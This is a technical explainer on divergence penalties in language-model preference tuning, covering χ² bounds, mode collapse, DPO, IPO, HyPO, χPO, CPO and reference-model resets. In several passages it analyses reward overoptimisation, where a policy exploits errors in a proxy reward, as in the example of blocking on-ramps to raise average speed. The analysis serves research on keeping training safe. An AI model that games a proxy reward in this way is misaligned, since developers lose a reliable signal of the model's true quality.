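KL is the average of the log-ratio d across responses, while χ² is the average of e^d − 1. At d = 5, those values are 5 and 147. In every row of the threshold table above, χ² is about 100, so raising the threshold does not reduce the χ² needed for the same gain, as it does with KL.

χ² also gives a guarantee about true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation c across the reference's behaviour. In one of their examples, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. A policy that maximises speed breaks the correlation by blocking the on-ramps so that traffic already on the motorway flows freely.

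To derive the guarantee, we can measure both rewards in standard deviations from their means under the reference. The proxy then equals c times the true reward plus √(1 − c²) times an uncorrelated error with a variance of one. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy can shift the mean of that error by at most √χ². Therefore

gain in true reward ≥ [gain in proxy − √((1 − c²) · χ²)] / c

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and tuning raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 2, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.19 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, it may have fallen by as much as 0.25. The guarantee requires the rewards to have finite variance, which the 1/t² example lacks, so limiting χ² does not fully protect against heavy tails either.

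Laidlaw and colleagues also propose comparing occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy reaches each state and takes each action there, instead of comparing only the actions chosen in each state. A penalty on differences in actions can miss a series of small changes that add up to a very different outcome. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference's actions, but the patient's glucose left the healthy range. The two comparisons are equivalent for a model that writes a single response to a prompt, but they could differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

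For language-model training, they tested these penalties with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The figures below are medians over five seeds, at the best coefficient for each penalty. Glucose scores are in thousands, and higher scores are better in both columns.

| Training | Language model, true reward | Glucose control, true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 16.37 | −72.6 |
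| No limit | 9.16 | −599.0 |
| KL on actions | 16.81 | −73.4 |
| χ² on actions | 16.94 | −74.8 |
| χ² on states and actions | Same as on actions | −47.6 |

For the language model, χ² outperformed KL by 0.13, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 between KL runs. Both penalties prevented the collapse that occurred without one. The choice of penalty mattered much more for glucose control, where training with either penalty on actions failed to produce a policy better than the reference.

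The main difficulty in comparing occupancy measures is that they have no closed form, so Laidlaw and colleagues train an extra network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and use its output to estimate the divergence. This network isn't needed for single responses, but χ² is harder to estimate than KL because the average of e^d can depend heavily on rare samples. The theory also sets the coefficient from the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. Developers usually don't know this correlation, so Laidlaw and colleagues searched over a range of coefficients. χPO, a variant of direct preference optimisation, also uses χ² divergence.

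### Losing variety within the limit

A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one has no heavy tail, because it can never exceed 1. But training on such rewards often makes the policy lose most of the reference model's ways of solving a problem. Researchers call this mode collapse, where a mode is a cluster of similar responses.

Reverse KL does little to discourage a model from losing rare modes. If a hundred unusual methods together make up 5 percent of the reference model's responses, removing them all can produce a divergence of just −log 0.95, or about 0.05 nats. At β = 0.001, the penalty is about 0.00005 units of reward, which noise in training can easily outweigh.

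#### Is reverse KL to blame?

Mode collapse has more to do with the target distribution, which often has only one mode, than with the direction of the divergence. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that the textbook description of reverse KL as "mode-seeking" and forward KL as "mass-covering" comes from fitting simple distributions, such as a single bell curve, to complicated ones. A flexible model can match a target with several modes using either direction.

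At β = 0.001, a response that scores 0.1 more than an equally likely alternative becomes e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³, times as probable under the optimal policy. When the rewards and the reference probabilities both differ, two responses are equally likely at only one coefficient:

β = (difference in reward) / (difference in log probability under the reference, with the sign reversed)

In one of the paper's simulations, a common response had a reward of 0.75 and a log probability of −4.05, while a rarer one had a reward of 1 and a log probability of −5.95. By the formula, the optimal policy makes the two equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90 = 0.13. As predicted, it favoured the common response at β = 0.15 and the rarer one at β = 0.10.

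A policy can collapse even if it gives every response some probability, because a response 10⁴³ times less likely than its rival will never be sampled in practice. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows formally that if the reference gives every response some probability, so does the KL-regularised optimum, and concludes that the policy can't collapse. But the result doesn't rule out probabilities too small to matter.

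The proposed fix in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* changes the reward. Among the responses that score above a threshold, it picks the one most likely under the reference as an anchor, z. Every other response y above the threshold then gets the reward

r(z) + β · [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

The added term cancels the differences in the reference's probabilities, so the optimal policy gives all these responses equal probability. If the reference writes one correct solution 100 times as often as another, the rarer solution gets a bonus of 4.6β. The paper reports better quality and diversity with both language models and models that generate molecules. However, the bonus is largest for the least likely text, so if the check mistakenly accepts a strange response, training will strongly favour it.

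#### ARMOR's measurements

When Huang and colleagues resumed training their 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, a KL penalty failed even though the reward was an exact check of the answer. With β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, the penalty only delayed the fall in competition accuracy. With β at 1, accuracy neither fell nor improved.

They blame the mode-seeking nature of reverse KL, because forward KL stayed high as reverse KL shrank. But they saw the same pattern whether the loss used k2, whose gradient matches that of reverse KL, or k3, whose gradient matches that of forward KL on fresh samples. If the direction of the KL were the main cause, k3 should have done better. The result fits better with the view that the strength of the penalty and the rewards matter more than direction.

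The ARMOR method drops the penalty and adds a correct response from the reference model to each group of samples. It then optimises a mixture of the policy and the reference, which is about 94 percent policy for this model. Average accuracy on three mathematics competitions rose from 40.6 to 45.8 percent for this model and from 45.6 to 54.3 percent for an 8-billion-parameter one. Coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 tries, also rose, by less than two points for each model.

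Adding reference responses was enough to keep accuracy from collapsing, while the mixture alone was not. Sampling takes about 25 percent more compute. With a different training algorithm, ARMOR raised mathematics scores by 1.7 points but slightly lowered those on general tests.

#### What happens when the network cannot reach the target

When a reward only marks answers right or wrong, the ideal policy under a weak KL penalty keeps the reference model's variety of correct answers. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) proves that as the penalty weight β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference distribution with wrong answers removed and correct ones kept in their original proportions. Real training can produce a very different distribution because the network may be unable to represent this one.

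His demonstration uses sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, which is true of 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The policy chooses the last token based only on the middle one, so its choice can't depend directly on the first. One way to produce a correct sequence is to repeat the same token throughout.

| β | Most common sequences |
|---|---|
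| 0.5 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread over many others |
| 0.2 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 000 (99.6%) |

The ideal policy would give about 49 percent of the probability to the six correct sequences with mixed tokens, but training almost eliminated them. Dymetman found another policy of the same limited kind that was much closer to the ideal in forward KL, but only 39 percent of its sequences were correct. A developer who needs only one correct answer might reasonably prefer the collapsed policy.

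A language model is far more flexible than this toy model, so the experiment shows a possible mechanism but not how often it occurs. It is still a reason to avoid setting β lower than necessary. If the reference is right 10 percent of the time, the ideal policy is right 90 percent of the time at β = 0.23 and 99.96 percent at β = 0.1. Lowering β further adds almost nothing to the ideal policy's accuracy, but it may push a limited network towards fewer distinct answers.

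#### Protecting only the correct answers

A full KL penalty also discourages the policy from abandoning the reference's mistakes. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the divergence into changes in the share of correct answers, the mix of correct answers and the mix of wrong answers. Only the mix of correct answers needs protecting, so the paper proposes a forward KL penalty on that part alone. The optimal policy is then always correct and keeps the reference's mix of correct answers.

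The paper proves that an ordinary penalty always leaves some wrong answers if the reference makes mistakes, though their share can be negligible. With a reference that is right 20 percent of the time, the optimal model under a reverse KL penalty is wrong 35 percent of the time at β = 0.5, but only 0.02 percent at β = 0.1. The stronger argument for the new penalty is that a developer can raise its coefficient to preserve variety without limiting accuracy. The new penalty needs a reliable check of correctness and a stored set of correct reference responses, so it suits mathematics better than open-ended writing.

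### What the limit still guarantees

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that staying near the reference suppresses useful improvement. Its method has no KL penalty and assumes that the true rewards for each prompt differ from the proxy rewards by at most δ in total. It then minimises the policy's largest possible shortfall, under any such rewards, against the best policy for those rewards. In practice, this adds a small bonus to the reward during GRPO training. The gold reward peaked at 1.43 with this method, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO.

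This method still needs a value for δ, and the best-performing version sets it from the measured KL. If δ is very large, the optimal policy chooses uniformly among all possible responses, most of which are gibberish. Repairing the reward is better than limiting its influence when the developer knows roughly how wrong the reward can be, but a KL limit does not require that knowledge.

When nobody can repair the proxy, a bound on KL still limits how often any particular fault can appear. If the reference produces a kind of response with probability q, and the policy does so with probability p, then the divergence is at least

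p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

Setting this equal to the bound gives the highest possible p for a single prompt:

| How often the reference produces the fault | Bound of 0.1 nats | Bound of 1 nat | Bound of 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in a thousand | 3.7% | 22% | 100% |
| Once in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% |
| Once in a trillion | 0.5% | 4.3% | 39% |

These limits hold for any reward, including one with heavy tails or the wrong sign. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if true quality is light-tailed, a bounded divergence limits how far average quality can rise. The same argument limits how far it can fall if the lower tail is also light. This second limit fails when a few responses could do enormous harm, because they can dominate the average even if the model rarely produces them.

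A bound on the average divergence over all prompts is weaker than the table suggests, because an average of 0.1 nats allows 10 nats on one prompt in a hundred. Even if the bound applies to each prompt, a model tuned within 10 nats of the reference could produce a fault in every response that the reference produces in one of a thousand. Developers can prevent such a fault more effectively by removing it from the reference model before tuning.

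## The divergence limit in direct preference optimisation

All the limits described so far rely on responses that the policy generates during training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the same penalised objective, and its loss contains both β and the reference model, but it trains only on a stored set of comparisons. DPO therefore has no policy samples from which to measure the KL divergence, and β doesn't limit the divergence.

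### From the optimum to a loss on pairs

The formula for π* gives the best policy for a reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use it in reverse, to find the reward for which a given policy would be best:

r(x, y) = β · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, and a reward model learns only from differences between two such responses, so Z(x) cancels. Let y_w be the response that labelers preferred and y_l the one they rejected, and define the gap

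h = log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]

The gap measures how much more training has raised the log probability of the winner than that of the loser. The predicted chance that a labeler prefers y_w is σ(βh), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). DPO minimises the average over the dataset of

loss = −log σ(β · h)

The code needs only the log probabilities of two stored responses under each model, and it can compute the reference model's in advance. The gradient raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of β · σ(−βh) that shrinks as the gap h grows.

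When labelers disagree about a pair, β controls the gap h as intended. If 73 percent of them prefer y_w and the dataset contains both outcomes in that proportion, the average loss is lowest when βh = 1. The gap is then 10 nats at β = 0.1 and 2 nats at β = 0.5, the same as under π*.

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on writing positive film reviews, where a sentiment classifier supplied the preferences. They measured reward and KL on test prompts every 100 steps. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every KL, even when PPO was trained on the classifier's scores. They could set a KL target for PPO, and tried values from 3 to 12 nats. For DPO they could only set β, which they varied from 0.05 to 5, and then sample from each policy to measure its KL from the reference model. The task suited DPO because the compared responses came from the model itself and the classifier could label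 as many as needed.

### When one response always wins

Most preference datasets contain each pair only once, so the loss sees a single outcome. It then falls with every increase in the gap and has no minimum:

| Gap h (nats) | Loss at β = 0.1 | Loss at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 0.007 |
| 50 | 0.007 | ~0 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | ~0 |

A larger β makes the gradient fade at a smaller gap, so the model usually drifts less from the reference in a training run of fixed length. But the gradient never reaches zero or changes direction, so the final gap also depends on the learning rate and the number of steps.

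*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to the preference model. If one response always wins, the model can fit the data only with an infinite difference in reward, which outweighs the KL penalty at any β. This is common in small samples. If 80 percent of people prefer a response, three labelers will all choose it about half the time.

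In ordinary RLHF, the reward model's scores stay finite because developers regularise it and it tends to underfit. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. Setting β does not by itself keep the gaps in implicit reward between preferred and rejected responses finite. In a real language model, they stay finite because the preference pairs share parameters and training stops after an epoch or so.

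#### IPO's finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO), which maximises the probability of beating a fixed comparison policy, minus β times the KL from the reference. (They write the coefficient as τ.) A probability can rise by at most 1, so the exact optimum is never more than 1/β nats from the reference. The loss for stored pairs is

loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

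At β = 0.1 the target is 5 nats, and training pushes the gap back down if it goes beyond that. Suppose there are only two responses, the reference writes each half the time, and the first always wins:

| β | First response under DPO | First response under IPO | KL under IPO (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 52% | 0.001 |
| 1 | 100% | 62% | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 99.3% | 0.65 |

Values of β are not directly comparable between the two methods. At β = 0.1, the gap for the pair on which labelers split 73 to 27 is 2.3 nats for IPO and 10 nats for DPO.

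In a test with three possible responses and one comparison of each pair, DPO converged on always choosing the top-ranked response at every β tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference when β was large. These toy problems involved no language model, but the argument has influenced later work. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) gives the same reason for using IPO: DPO's unbounded reward can dominate the KL term.

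However, a finite gap does not bound the KL divergence. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that both losses control the ratio between the two responses' probabilities but not the probabilities themselves. If training lowers both log-probabilities by 20 nats, h does not change, and the lost probability has to go to other responses.

### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

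DPO and IPO have no proxy reward model for the policy to exploit, yet the policy's quality also rises and then falls as KL grows. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports experiments in summarising Reddit posts, with 92,000 preference pairs and Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained each size with DPO, IPO and SLiC, a method whose loss becomes zero once βh reaches 1. They used seven values of β to vary the divergence, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the dataset's on 256 held-out prompts.

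With all three methods, win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. Runs with a weak limit often did best after only a quarter of an epoch, then got worse as the KL kept rising. The 1-billion-parameter models reached much higher KLs than the larger models at the same settings and began to overoptimise almost immediately.

IPO generally reached a lower KL than the other methods at the same β, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with it showed little or no overoptimisation. SLiC behaved much like DPO, even though its loss, like IPO's, stops rewarding a wider gap once the gap reaches a target. This may be because IPO's loss also reduces a gap that exceeds the target, while SLiC's does not.

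Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, with win rate in place of the gold score, had half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in the square root of KL fitted about as well as the formula, so the data support a rise and then a fall in win rate as KL grows, but not that formula in particular. With 256 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the exact position of a peak is uncertain.

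Penalising length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. The researchers also could not have used the training statistics to find the best checkpoint, because within each model size, win rate had no clear relationship with either the loss or how accurately the policy's implied rewards ranked the preference pairs.

The paper attributes the decline to how little the comparisons constrain the space of responses. Suppose there are three possible responses, A, B and C, and the dataset says once that A beats B and once that B beats A. If the reference gives A and B equal probability, any policy that also does so minimises DPO's loss. Such a policy could write A and B half the time each, or it could almost always write C. If the reference writes C once in a million tries, the second policy's KL divergence from the reference is about 13.8 nats.

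A small experiment suggests that training can reach such solutions. The researchers trained a recurrent network on three example sequences, then on a single preference between two sequences. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved much of the probability to sequences that were in neither the examples nor the preference pair. The set-up exaggerates the shortage of data, but a real preference dataset also covers only a tiny fraction of possible responses.

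### Coverage and reverse KL

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) turn this into a formal difference between DPO and RLHF in *The Importance of Online Data*. For DPO they require global coverage, which means that no policy under consideration makes any response more than C times as probable as the reference does. If the policies are unrestricted, the reference must give every response a probability of at least 1/C. For RLHF they need the same condition only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

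To see why DPO needs more, suppose the reference writes responses A and B half the time each, both have a true reward of 0, and β is 0.1. If a policy's implied rewards for A and B are both too low by 0.01, its log-ratios are both −0.1, so it writes A or B 90.5 percent of the time. The other 9.5 percent can go to a response C that the reference never writes. The reverse KL is then infinite, although the implied rewards are off by only 0.01 on everything the reference writes. Song and colleagues prove that the same can happen with IPO.

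A language model with a standard output layer gives every string a nonzero probability, so in practice the divergence is large but finite. If the reference gives C a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, the example policy's divergence from the reference is 9.2 nats.

RLHF avoids this if its reward model's scores stay between −R and R. The optimal policy must score at least as well on the penalised objective as the reference does, so β · KL can't exceed the gain in reward, which is at most 2R. The KL is therefore at most 2R/β. This bound is often very loose. For example, with scores between −5 and 5 and β = 0.05, it is 200 nats.

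#### Adding a measured KL term

Song and colleagues also propose a remedy, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO). It keeps the DPO loss on stored pairs, and its code also applies a KL penalty estimated from responses that the policy generates to the prompts. The penalty uses the correct reverse-KL gradient, the one that comes from putting k1 in the reward. The new responses need no labels or reward model, but generating them makes HyPO less simple than DPO.

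They tested HyPO on Reddit summaries of at most 53 tokens, with GPT-4 as judge:

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The larger DPO model's KL divergence is at least 1.3 nats per token after one epoch, several times the targets of 0.15 to 0.33 nats per token that researchers have set for controllers. When training continued for five epochs, HyPO also kept the KL lower than DPO did. Even so, 49 nats is a large divergence from the reference for such short texts.

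#### A stronger penalty inside the loss

χPO limits drift without sampling from the policy. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) adds a χ² penalty to the KL penalty before deriving the loss. Write z for π/π_ref. The reward implied by a policy is then β · (z + log z) plus a constant, so χPO's loss has z + log z wherever DPO's has log z.

With the extra z, a large increase in probability requires a much larger reward gap. Suppose the reward gap is 1, β is 0.1 and the loser's probability has not changed. DPO's optimum makes the winner about 22,000 times as probable as under the reference, while χPO's makes it 8.8 times as probable. The extra z hardly affects decreases, because z is close to zero for a response that the policy has almost stopped writing. If the winner's probability stays the same, the loser's log-probability has to fall by 10 nats under DPO and 9 under χPO.

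The paper proves a bound on how far χPO's true reward can fall short of a given comparison policy's. With a suitable β, the bound depends on how well the reference covers that policy, measured by the average of π/π_ref over the policy's responses. The reference does not have to cover every policy that training might produce. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that the network can represent the optimum of the modified objective. Song and colleagues conjecture that a KL penalty alone is too weak for such a guarantee, because a policy can have a modest KL and still make some responses far more probable than the reference does.

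In preliminary experiments on Reddit summaries, χPO and DPO did about equally well after one epoch at β = 0.05. χPO's advantage grew with more epochs. χPO also had a much lower KL at the same β, but adding a second penalty should reduce drift anyway, so the results over several epochs are better evidence that it resists overoptimisation.

### When the reference prefers the wrong response

Even a pair that the data cover well can end up in the wrong order. Define the preference margin of a policy as

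δ = log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x)

It is positive when the policy is more likely to write the winner than the loser. If the winner's reward is higher by Δr, the formula for π* gives

δ* = δ_ref + Δr/β

If Δr is 1 and β is 0.1, the reward adds 10 nats to the winning response's log-probability margin over the losing one. If the losing response is 12 nats more likely under the reference model, it is still 2 nats more likely under π*.

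Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO's derivation implicitly assumes that δ* is positive for every pair in the dataset. They conclude that if this assumption fails for any pair, DPO and RLHF optimise different objectives. RLHF allows a negative margin as the best trade-off between reward and KL, while DPO still pushes the policy to improve on the reference.

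They are also concerned that DPO may stop while the policy still prefers the rejected response. In the example, once training has moved the margin from −12 to −2, the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.313 and the gradient's weight has almost halved. A run could end there with a healthy-looking loss and a margin that is still negative. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) had already proved something similar for IPO. At β = 0.1, IPO's loss for this pair is zero when the margin has risen by 5 nats to −7, so the policy still favours the rejected response.

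#### What the assumption decides

The failure is real, but the assumption does not determine whether DPO and RLHF agree. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the algebra behind DPO holds regardless of the sign of δ*. The two objectives differ because DPO's loss pushes the margin towards infinity while δ* is finite. This happens whenever the data contain only one outcome for a pair, whether or not the assumption holds. If the reference favoured the loser by only 5 nats, δ* would be +5, and DPO would still push the margin past it.

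If the data instead contain both outcomes in the proportions that the rewards predict, DPO's optimum is −2 in the first case and +5 in the second, the same as for π*. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove more generally that DPO has the same optimum as RLHF with a reward model fitted to the same comparisons, provided that a best-fitting reward model exists. This holds whichever response the reference prefers. The assumption therefore determines whether the shared optimum agrees with the labelers.

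Yang and colleagues found that the assumption failed for 45.5 percent of pairs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and β = 0.1. The reward added only 0.2 nats to the margin on average, while the reference model's margins had a standard deviation of 47 nats.

The exact percentage depends on the reward's scale. Adding 0.2 nats at β = 0.1 means an average reward difference of 0.02. If that difference is interpreted as log odds, the labels would be almost random. But if the reference's margins are roughly normally distributed, an average difference of 1 would still leave about 37 percent of pairs in violation. Length probably explains much of the spread in the margins, because a longer response usually has a lower total log probability even when each of its tokens is likely under the reference.

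#### A constraint on margins, not on KL

Yang and colleagues propose constrained preference optimisation (CPO), which adds γ times the average preference margin to the RLHF objective. The resulting loss is

−log σ(β · h − γ · [1/π_ref(y_w | x) + 1/π_ref(y_l | x)])

The subtracted term requires a wider gap before the loss becomes small. The formula can't be used as written for whole responses, because 1/π_ref can be too large. If the reference gives a response a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, 1/π_ref is about 10⁴³, so the reported γ of 0.25 presumably applies to length-normalised probabilities. A stricter variant, E-CPOC, requires every pair's margin to exceed a fixed positive value. It has proofs but no experiments yet.

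Neither version limits KL, despite the word "constrained". Both can increase it, because a policy has to move further from the reference to reverse one of the reference's strong preferences. If the two responses in the example were the only ones possible, raising the margin from −12 to 0 would require a KL divergence of 5.3 nats. A developer who adopts CPO to correct wrongly ordered pairs still needs a separate check on drift.

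On the Arena-Hard benchmark, CPO won 32.6 percent of comparisons and DPO 28.9 percent. On AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for length, the figures were 26.6 and 25.1 percent. The advantage was larger when the researchers deliberately damaged the reference by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from part of the dataset:

| Share of the data used to damage the reference | Pairs that violate the assumption | DPO | CPO |
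|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

The last two columns are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 from a newer judge, so they are not comparable with the earlier figures. They suggest that CPO handles a poor reference much better. But the comparison does not hold KL equal, so part of the advantage may come simply from moving further from the poor reference.

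### Tuning a DPO run

Because β does not determine the divergence, the developer has to sample from the tuned model to measure it. One response to each of several hundred held-out prompts gives a usable estimate without labels.

The log-ratios that DPO computes during training can't replace this measurement, because they come from stored responses. If the reference was fine-tuned on the winning responses, the winners resemble samples from the reference, so their average log-ratio is roughly minus the forward KL and falls as that divergence grows. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* notes that the winners' probabilities then normally fall during training, and that win rates at first improve as they do. A fall therefore does not show that a run has failed, and its size does not give the reverse KL.

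A developer should sweep β and training length together, since a policy trained with a large β for many epochs can drift as far from the reference model as one trained with a small β for few. Three runs at β = 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3, each with checkpoints after an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of an epoch, give twelve policies to compare. The early checkpoints matter most for small β, where quality may peak well before the epoch ends. If the learning rate decays over the run, a checkpoint at a quarter of an epoch differs from a complete run of that length, so the developer should retrain with the chosen β and length before relying on them.

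The developer then uses a plot of held-out win rate against measured KL to choose a checkpoint, as in reinforcement learning. If no checkpoint below the KL ceiling is good enough, adding a sampled KL term like HyPO's may help. Collecting new comparisons of the tuned model's own responses would also improve coverage, whether or not the developer updates the reference at the same time.

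## Choosing, updating or dropping the reference model

A KL limit keeps the policy close to the reference model, so changing the reference changes what the limit permits. Developers usually use the SFT model as the reference and freeze it for the whole run. Some instead use a checkpoint from earlier tuning, replace the reference with newer copies of the policy during training, or train without a reference.

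### What a KL figure means under each choice

| Reference | What the KL measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen SFT model | Total movement during preference tuning | Changes made by SFT itself |
| Checkpoint from earlier tuning | Movement since that checkpoint | Changes made in earlier stages |
| Copy of the policy, replaced at intervals | Movement since the last replacement | Movement before it |
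| Moving average of the policy | Roughly how fast the policy is moving | Total distance |
| None | Nothing, unless the developer compares the policy with a saved model | Everything |

Replacing the reference, or "resetting" it, lets the policy move much further from the original model than the limit on a single round would allow. Suppose the original model produces some fault once in a million responses and the reward favours that fault. Each round of training may move the policy at most 1 nat from its reference, and the resulting policy then becomes the new reference.

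| Round | Highest possible rate of the fault | KL from the round's reference (nats) | KL from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 68% | 1.0 | 8.7 |
| 3 | 100% | 0.4 | 13.8 |

Every round respects its limit, and the logged figures add up to only 2.4 nats, yet the policy now produces the fault every time.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the policy after t rounds when the reference is reset to the latest policy after each round. If every round reaches its optimum, the policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(t · r/β), where π_ref is the original model. A single round with a coefficient of β/t has the same optimum. With normally distributed rewards, dividing β by t multiplies the divergence by t², so ten rounds of 1 nat each end 100 nats from the original. With resets, a limit therefore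 controls how far the policy moves in each round, and only the number of rounds controls how far it ends up from the original model.

### Resets in long training runs

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a well-known run that periodically reset the reference model. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from a pretrained model with GRPO, using automatic checks of answers and format as the reward. The KL coefficient was 0.001, and the latest policy replaced the reference every 400 steps. The run lasted 10,400 steps, or 26 such periods, and accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. DeepSeek used the same coefficient and interval for the first reinforcement learning stage of R1. The result shows that a long run can succeed with resets, but it doesn't separate their effect from that of the rest of the training setup.

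In *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instructions, with β = 0.0001. They found that the KL term could come to dominate the loss and slow the policy's progress, so they periodically copied the current policy into the reference and cleared the optimiser's running averages. Huang, Jiang and colleagues report that ProRL (2025) also reset the reference periodically, because a penalty towards a fixed one had begun to dominate.

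The k3 estimator may explain how the KL penalty could dominate despite such a small coefficient, because its value grows in proportion to π_ref/π. If training has cut a token's probability to a ten-thousandth of its reference value, k3 is about 10,000 for that token. Multiplying by 0.0001 gives a penalty of about 1, which is as large as a typical normalised reward in GRPO. Resetting the reference model to the current policy brings all these ratios back to one.

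The NVIDIA training took eight consecutive runs. Near the end of the first, scores on held-out programming problems fell sharply. The researchers reset the reference model and optimiser, kept the other settings unchanged, and validation scores improved again. This is their cleanest evidence for resets, although resetting the optimiser could have helped too. In later runs, the researchers also changed the data, the reward, the number of samples or the length limit. In the third run, for example, responses suddenly grew longer because the model repeated its answers and failed to stop, so the researchers penalised unfinished responses.

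#### Why a fixed reference can stall a run

Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that a fixed reference can make training extremely slow even when the starting model is good. They construct a problem in which the starting model gives the best response at least one time in six. Ordinary policy-gradient training first makes that response exponentially rare, even as the average reward rises, and then needs exponentially many steps to recover it. The gradient for each response is proportional to its current probability, so a common and fairly good response can gain probability at the expense of a better one.

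This happens at every strength of KL penalty. β has to be small for the policy to get close to the highest reward, and a small penalty counteracts this only after the policy has almost stopped producing the best response.

With resets, the penalty can stay strong in each round. If C is the average number of tries the original model needs to produce a best response, and every round reaches its optimum, then after t rounds

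shortfall from the highest reward ≤ β · log C / t

With C = 100 and β = 1, about 92 rounds bring the shortfall down to 0.05. Guaranteeing the same shortfall in one round would require a β of about 0.011. The guarantee also covers rounds that only approximate their optimum, and simplified versions of PPO. The paper's full results on how much training is needed assume a model that learns only a linear layer on top of fixed features, which is much simpler than tuning a whole network.

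The guarantee concerns the reward that training maximises. Resets make that reward easier to optimise, so if it contains an exploitable error, they help the policy reach the exploit.

Ackermann and colleagues nevertheless found that resets can help with a learned reward model. They compared resets with a schedule that kept the original reference and used a coefficient β/i in round i. In theory, both have the same optimum in every round. The schedule worked better than a fixed β, but resets worked best. Their explanation is that a reset keeps the policy near the region where the previous round found good responses, whereas a weaker penalty around the original model lets the policy move away from that model in any direction. More training steps between resets also improved the trade-off between gold reward and KL.

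### Updating the reference in DPO

DPO measures the gap h between the preferred and rejected responses relative to the reference, and its gradient shrinks as h grows. If the gap has reached 50 nats at β = 0.1, resetting the reference to the current model returns the gap to zero and makes the gradient's weight about 75 times as large. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, suggest that this could help a run get out of a phase in which the probabilities of both responses keep falling and other text gains the lost probability.

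They tested two kinds of update. A hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ steps. A soft update moves the reference's parameters a fraction α of the way towards the policy's at every step. With α = 0.6, a policy that moves steadily is less than one step ahead of its reference. Because this gap stays small, the gradient hardly shrinks, and β is a very poor predictor of the policy's final distance from the SFT model.

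With Pythia models tuned at β = 0.05, results depended on model size. GPT-4 compared 500 pairs of responses for each setting. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model on dialogue, soft updates with α = 0.6 won 42.4 percent of comparisons with ordinary DPO and lost 32.4 percent. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the same setting won 35.0 percent and lost 40.6 percent. Hard updates with τ = 512 won more often than they lost in five of six combinations of model size and task.

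The gains in length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 were larger with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model, using α = 0.8 or τ = 32.

| Method | Fixed reference | Soft updates | Hard updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2% | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| IPO | 14.4% | 29.5% | 28.1% |

Gorbatovski and colleagues reproduced another paper's set-up and took the fixed-reference figures from that paper, so small differences in training could explain part of the gap.

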